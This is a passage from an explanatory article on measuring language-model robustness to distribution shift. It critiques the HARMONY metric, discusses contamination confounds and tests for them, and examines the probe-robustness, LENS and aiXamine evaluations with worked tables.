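The second model's four scores are all equally far from the mean, so it gets a perfect 1 even though none of them is within 15 points of the mean. The last two models get the same value, although one falls by 60 points on the fourth test set and the other by 10. The table shows that HARMONY does not measure the size of a failure, though real benchmarks with many subdomains will seldom be this neat. Uzunoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that HARMONY, unlike variance, does not measure the size of differences, and they recommend using it in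 addition to the separate scores.

High HARMONY doesn't mean high accuracy, either. On a college biology test, the smallest Qwen3 model evaluated performed more evenly than one about seven times larger (a HARMONY of 0.95 versus 0.76), but its accuracy was much lower (47.2% versus 82.6%).

The most important caveat for robustness comes from the HARMONY paper itself, which notes that the metric concerns whether a score represents the parts of its own benchmark, "rather than robustness to external shift". A sentiment model could do equally well on four review sites, and so have a HARMONY of 1, and still fail on tweets.

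### What to publish beside the mean

A useful report gives the score on each shift, identifies the lowest, and lists the weights used in any average. The table below shows what this might look like for A and B, assuming 1,000 test examples for each shift. The ranges are 95% intervals for the error from testing on a limited number of examples.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the first three shifts | 80 ± 2.5 | 95 ± 1.4 |
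| Fourth shift | 80 ± 2.5 | 35 ± 3.0 |
| Equal-weight mean | 80 ± 1.2 | 80 ± 0.9 |
| Expected score if the fourth shift is 5% of use | 80 ± 1.4 | 92 ± 0.8 |
| Expected score if the fourth shift is 50% of use | 80 ± 1.4 | 65 ± 1.5 |

For independent test sets, the standard error of a weighted average is

SE = √(Σ q(d)² · SE(d)²),

where SE(d) is the standard error on one test set. B's mean has a narrower interval than A's, even though it is a much worse description of what B does. The interval covers only the error in measuring these four scores. If the four shifts were a random sample of all possible shifts, which is almost never true, the standard error of B's mean as an estimate for shifts in general would be about 15 points.

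Separate scores can mislead too, and they need intervals even more than the average does because each rests on fewer examples. Uzunoğlu and colleagues point out that on a college physics test, Qwen3-4B has a lower overall score than Qwen3-14B but beats it on electromagnetism by 83.3% to 66.7%. Electromagnetism makes up 5.9% of the test, or about six questions, so the two models differ there by one correct answer.

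A large number of questions can make a score look more precise than it is. The new Wikipedia test set for SQuAD has 7,938 questions but only 48 articles. If one article is hard for a model, the model may get many of that article's questions wrong, so a confidence interval that treats the questions as independent will probably be too narrow. Resampling whole articles instead of single questions would account for this dependence.

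Variation between training runs is a separate source of uncertainty. In the tumour task in *WILDS*, accuracy on the new hospital averaged 70.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The test set has 85,054 image patches, so a confidence interval that treats the patches as independent would be only about ±0.3 points. Two networks trained the same way could easily differ by far more than that.

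Which interval to use depends on the question. A hospital that will install one trained network needs that network's score and an interval over examples, because the other nine runs are irrelevant to its patients. A researcher who claims that a training method improves robustness needs the variation between runs. For an average over several shifts, the researcher should calculate the average within each run and then compare these averages across runs, since a favorable initialization may raise scores on all the shifts at once.

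Separate scores let users apply their own weights, and they also keep specialised improvements visible. *WILDS* says that a method would be "a substantial advance" if it helped greatly with one type of shift and not with others. A gain of 10 points on one dataset would raise an average over ten datasets by only one point.

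## What counts as a shift for a large language model

Interpreting results from GLUE-style robustness suites requires knowing what a model was trained on. Amazon reviews are clearly new to a classifier trained only on SST-2's film reviews. They may not be new to a large language model, because developers train these models on much of the public web and often don't disclose which texts they used. If such a model does well on Amazon reviews, it could be because it handles unfamiliar text well or because the text was already familiar. Researchers have tried defining shift in several other ways, which do not all measure the same thing.

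### Two unknown distributions

The usual definition of a shift, a difference in P(X, Y) between the training and test data, is hard to apply to a large language model even when its developers publish their data sources. The web contains film reviews, phone reviews and English exams, so almost any English test set resembles some part of it. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data as blurry for this reason. For such a model, a move from film reviews to phone reviews is more like a subpopulation shift than a domain shift, but outsiders don't know the proportions of each in the training data.

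The distribution of prompts in real use is also often undefined, as Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*. When they reweighted the prompts in existing benchmarks, scores changed by as much as 10% and models moved by up to five places in a ranking of 14.

Tamang and colleagues describe shifts for language models more loosely, as changes of language, domain or task. They expect performance to fall abruptly only under severe changes, such as a move to another language or to highly specialised jargon. Words can also change meaning, as when a negative word becomes slang for something good. These examples are reasonable, but whether jargon is new to a model depends on what the model was trained on.

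Researchers can avoid the problem by training a model themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains one on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-4 and presumably free of typing errors, so typos should be new to the model. The size of the shift is set by choosing what share of the words in the test stories get one typo each. The model reads one character at a time, so a typo cannot also change how the text splits into larger pieces. But commercial models are trained on web text, where typos are common, so this experiment cannot show how large a shift typos are for them.

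### Three explanations for a small drop

Suppose a language model scores 90 on film reviews and 89 on Amazon reviews. It may be robust to the change of source. Or its training data may have included the Amazon test reviews or close copies of them (contamination). Or the Amazon reviews may be easier, and the model would have scored 95 on them if they had been as familiar as the film reviews. More than one of these explanations can be true.

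A simple calculation shows how much contamination can matter. If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the test examples and would otherwise get a share s right, its expected score is

c + (1 − c)s = s + c(1 − s).

The invented example below starts with true scores of 80 and 70 and assumes that the model has memorised a quarter of each contaminated test set.

| Contaminated test set | ID score | Shifted score | Drop |
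|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Shifted only | 80 | 77.5 | 2.5 |
| ID only | 85 | 70 | 15 |
| Both | 85 | 77.5 | 7.5 |

Contamination can therefore make a model look either more or less robust than it is. The "ID only" case is realistic because GLUE's datasets have been public for years and many websites host copies.

To separate the three explanations, researchers need more than the two original scores:

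| Explanation | Score on newly written examples of the same kind and difficulty | Scores of other models and of people |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Stays high | Comparable models lose more |
| Contamination | Falls | Models that cannot have seen the test set lose more |
| Easier test set | Stays high | Almost everyone does well |

New examples alone cannot show that a model is robust, because its score should also stay high if the examples are easy. Comparisons with other models can also mislead, since the models that cannot have seen a test set are usually older and weaker. A fair comparison needs models with similar in-distribution scores, and the test that produces those scores must be uncontaminated too.

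Writing new examples of equal difficulty takes care, but Miller and colleagues came close with their new Wikipedia test set for SQuAD. Researchers can also check difficulty by having people answer both the old and new questions.

### What contamination tests can establish

The most direct test is to search the training data for word sequences from the test set. This is practical for very large collections and finds exact or nearly exact copies. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) point out in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* that this search may miss the same content in different words. Finding a copy is good evidence that the model saw the material, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it didn't.

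*OODBench* (2026), a suite of shifted tests for models that take both images and text, uses a broader check based on similarity in meaning. It estimates with 95% confidence that for at least 90% of open models, the training data overlaps with one of its image sets by no more than 5%. By the formula above, memorising 5% of a test set would raise a true score of 70 by at most 1.5 points. That limit excludes any benefit from training on similar images that don't meet the criterion for overlap. The check uses images from the training part of COCO, a public photo collection, but the shifted test set uses images from the validation part. OODBench bases its estimate for closed models on the result for open ones, which assumes that their training data is similar in the relevant respects.

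Outsiders can test a closed model only through its outputs or, if the developer provides them, the probabilities it assigns to text. They can give it the first half of a test example and check whether it reproduces the second half word for word. They can also check whether it assigns a higher probability to the examples in their published order than in shuffled orders, which a model that was not trained on the file should not consistently do. A clear positive result on either test is good evidence that the model was trained on the test data. A negative result is hard to interpret, because a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it.

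A model trained on a text also hasn't always been exposed to the answer. Amazon reviews usually appear next to their star ratings, which are close to sentiment labels, but MNLI labels appear only in copies of the dataset.

Recent studies often could not determine whether a model had seen the test data. Boglioni and colleagues left the question open for OPT and OLMo2, as did Yang and colleagues for OpenAI's models.

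Texts that have changed since training offer another kind of evidence. Seegmiller and Preum cite a 2025 study by Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, which found that reading comprehension could decline by up to 70% as passages diverged from the versions in the pretraining data. This would be consistent with a model relying partly on familiarity, although some of the revised passages may also have been harder to understand.

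### Fine-tuning data as the reference

When a model's training distribution is unknown, researchers can instead measure shift from the data used in the last stage of training, which they control. GLUE-X and BOSS already do this with their pretrained models. Researchers can then establish that a test set differs from the fine-tuning data without knowing what the pretraining data contained. This measures how well what a model learned in fine-tuning carries over to other data, which is narrower than how well it handles text it has never seen.

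Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, apply this approach to uncertainty probes, which are small models trained to predict from a language model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. They keep the number of training examples fixed and change the probe's training data in five steps, from the dataset it is tested on to a single dataset for a different task.

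They score a probe by discarding the answers it considers least reliable and measuring how correct the remaining answers are. If AUC is the area under the resulting curve, the score is

PRR = (AUC of the probe − AUC of random discarding) / (AUC of perfect discarding − AUC of random discarding).

A PRR of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. The table shows results for short answers by Llama-3.1-8B. SAPLMA is a probe on a middle layer, and HUQ-SATMD combines a probe with the probability the language model assigned to its answer. MSP uses that probability alone and needs no training.

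| Training data for the probe | SAPLMA | HUQ-SATMD | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Many datasets, but not the tested one | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

HUQ-SATMD scored as well in the many-dataset case as on its own kind of data, but it did worse than chance when trained on one other dataset for the same task. If Stacey and colleagues had tested only the many-dataset case, they might have concluded that it was perfectly robust. The results also did not follow the intended order of difficulty, because both probes did better after training on a different task than after training on one other dataset for the same task. Judging the size of a shift from a description of the datasets is therefore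 risky.

Many evaluations would miss such reversals. Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier work on these probes and found that 54% of papers tested only one type of shift, and that no two used the same combination of shifted datasets. They also found that 61% left out strong supervised baselines and 46% left out strong unsupervised ones such as MSP. No probe in the table clearly beat MSP when the training and test data differed.

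### Text written after training

Researchers can avoid contamination by testing a model on text written after its training data was collected, but newer text is not necessarily shifted. A film review written last week is probably much like one from last year, so a set of such reviews is closer to a clean in-distribution (ID) test than to a shifted one.

A model that cannot name the winner of an election held after its training ended lacks a fact that greater robustness would not supply. *Robustness in Large Language Models* lists unfamiliar knowledge, style and language as separate challenges in out-of-distribution generalisation. A test made from recent material may involve any of them, so a lower score needs further analysis to identify the cause. Recent material also stops being unfamiliar to new models once developers train them on it.

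### Differences between users' prompts

LENS, the framework that Seegmiller and Preum introduced in April 2026, measures shift between groups of real prompts. Its data comes from WildChat, a collection of a million queries to OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. People got free access to the models in return for allowing researchers to use their queries. Seegmiller and Preum kept the opening English prompt of each conversation with the model's response, leaving 479,000 pairs, and divided them in three ways:

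- **Time:** 12 consecutive periods with equal numbers of prompts.
- **User group:** eight groups defined by when users first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day.
- **Geography:** nine regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

This gave 192 combinations of training data and test prompts from a different group. For each combination, they fine-tuned two copies of the same base model on equal numbers of prompts and responses. One copy learned from the combination's training data, and the other, called the oracle, learned from the group that supplied the test prompts. GPT-4o then judged which copy gave the better answer to each of 100 test prompts. They used three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which made 57,600 comparisons in total. Both copies had the same pretraining, so any contamination at that stage affected both.

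One of several measures of the shift itself was MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 that compares two groups of prompts. MAUVE sorts the model's internal representations of the prompts into clusters and calculates what share of each group falls into each cluster. It then mixes the two lists of shares, P and Q, in every proportion, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and measures how far each list is from the mixtures. A value near 1 means the groups are almost the same. Random samples from all the prompts scored 0.96.

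| Difference between groups | Mean MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44.4% | 37.1% | 15.9% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87.2% | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| Geography | 0.05 | 88.2% | 1.0% | 8.8% |

The abstract reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the average share of comparisons that the first copy lost, not a fall in accuracy. Two equally good models would each lose half of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. Of those comparisons, the oracle won only about 54% for time, but 98% for user groups and 99% for geography. A model can lose almost every comparison and still give acceptable answers, because the judge only compared its answers with the other model's.

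MAUVE does not explain the difference between these results. Prompts from different user groups resembled each other slightly more than prompts from different periods did, yet the models lost about twice as often across groups. For example, the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of comparisons on California's, although the MAUVE score between the two was 0.54, the same as the average between periods.

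The way LENS chooses the oracle's training data probably explains part of this. In the experiments on time, the oracle learned from all periods up to and including the test period. If the first copy learned from periods 0 to 3 and the test used period 7, half of the oracle's examples came from periods 0 to 3 and only about an eighth came from period 7. For user groups and regions, all of the oracle's examples came from the target group. The oracle had a much smaller advantage in the experiments on time, so the loss rates for time and for user groups are not directly comparable. Within the experiments on time, both the shift and the loss rate increased with the gap between training and testing.

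Even so, a win rate below 2% is surprisingly low for two copies of one model that learned from the same kind of source. LENS reports a random baseline for MAUVE but not for the loss rate. Comparing two copies trained on different samples from the same user group would show how often one copy loses when there is no shift. The loss rate could also be inflated if the judge favors the answer in a particular position, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation because the same judge gave much closer results for time.

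The regional differences may not be entirely geographical. Two of the published examples from Pennsylvania are requests for scripts about American college sports, and two from Massachusetts are requests for vividly detailed stories. A few people who send many similar prompts could account for much of a region's sample. One of the examples from Paris is in French, so the English filter was not perfect.

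Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a prompt is to the fine-tuned model, instead showed no shift between user groups. It was no higher for prompts from other user groups than for random samples, which Seegmiller and Preum attribute to the model's vast pretraining data. Yet the models lost 87% of comparisons on these other groups. A prompt can contain familiar language and still require a kind of answer that the model did not learn from the fine-tuning examples.

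The abstract's figure of 4.68 million training prompts counts the same data again for each combination and base model, so there is less separate evidence than the figure suggests. LENS gives a developer who fine-tunes a small model on one group of customers good reason to test it on the next group. It provides much less evidence about large general-purpose assistants, which it did not train or compare.

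### Restyled sentences and the aiXamine score

Researchers can test how a model handles changes to a prompt's wording or format without knowing what was in its training data. If the correct answer stays the same, they can compare the model's answers before and after the change. *Robustness in Large Language Models* lists paraphrases and reordered multiple-choice options among the small changes that can affect a model's answers. However, if a model memorised the original wording, a lower score on a paraphrase may reflect contamination of the original more than difficulty with paraphrases.

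*aiXamine*, the 2025 collection of safety and security tests, uses changes of this kind for its "OOD Robustness Score". It describes the score as covering "diverse, unseen scenarios". In fact, the whole score comes from one test, in which models label film-review sentences from SST-2 as positive or negative after a program has restyled them. The ten versions are:

- One with misspellings and extra spaces.
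- One with individual words replaced by Shakespearean ones.
- Eight paraphrases, two each in the style of the Bible, Romantic poetry, Shakespeare and tweets.

The score is the plain average over these versions, so it covers one task, one source of sentences and only changes of style. It does not test other languages, unfamiliar subjects, longer documents or questions that require knowledge. aiXamine's separate adversarial score uses five tasks, but these also come from GLUE, through AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++.

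Some of the paraphrases may have lost the original meaning. In one example from the paper, the original sentence praises a film as "a refreshingly serious look at young women". A Romantic version ends at "the film's young ladies' view", before the praise, and a Shakespearean one changes the serious look to a "soberly sad" one. The original positive label is no longer clearly right, so a model that disagrees with it may have understood the new sentence correctly. AdvGLUE used human annotators to remove examples like these, but the description of aiXamine's test mentions no such check.

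The results table has no column for the unaltered sentences, so readers cannot calculate how much a model's score dropped on the altered ones. Qwen2.5-14B scored 62.70, but it might have done almost as badly on the original film reviews under the same instructions. The table below shows five of the models. Its last column gives the number of sentences per style that is consistent with all ten percentages published for that model.

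| Model | OOD Robustness Score | Sentences per style implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| IDA-Llama3.1-8B | 89.54 | 802 |
| Grok 3 | 88.86 | 872 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 54.37 | 300 |
| R1-Qwen2.5-14B | 30.51 | 197 |
| R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 14.07 | 91 |

These totals suggest that aiXamine scored the models on different numbers of sentences, which the description of the test does not mention. If the omitted sentences were harder or easier than the rest, the scores are not comparable.

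The two lowest scores are also far below the roughly 50% that a model would get by guessing between two labels. R1-Qwen2.5-14B got every sentence wrong in AdvGLUE's sentiment test, which is very hard to explain as a weakness in judging sentiment. Both R1 models learned from examples of written-out reasoning, and aiXamine presents their low scores as evidence that this training damages robustness. The scores could equally reflect frequent failures to give the one-word answer that the instructions required. Scores on the original sentences would help to show which explanation is right.

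The top scores in the table differ only slightly. The paper's text reports scores above 90% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and ChatGPT-4o, but its table lists 88.62 and 86.95. IDA-Llama3.1-8B, a small open model, ranks first, ahead of Grok 3. This ranking is plausible for restyled film reviews, but a buyer who took the score's name literally might conclude that the small model is the safest choice for unfamiliar data in general.

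The score also makes up one eighth of aiXamine's overall score, because the platform gives its eight areas equal weight. Classifying restyled film reviews therefore counts as much as all five hallucination tests combined. Buyers have some reason to rely on a platform like this. *aiXamine* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic test their models against different safety and security benchmarks, which makes their results hard to compare.

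aiXamine may already have the data for a more informative score. SST-2's development set has 872 sentences, and the 9,592 sentences in the test are exactly 11 times that number, enough for the ten restyled versions and the originals. Publishing accuracy on the originals would let readers see how much each style lowers a model's score.
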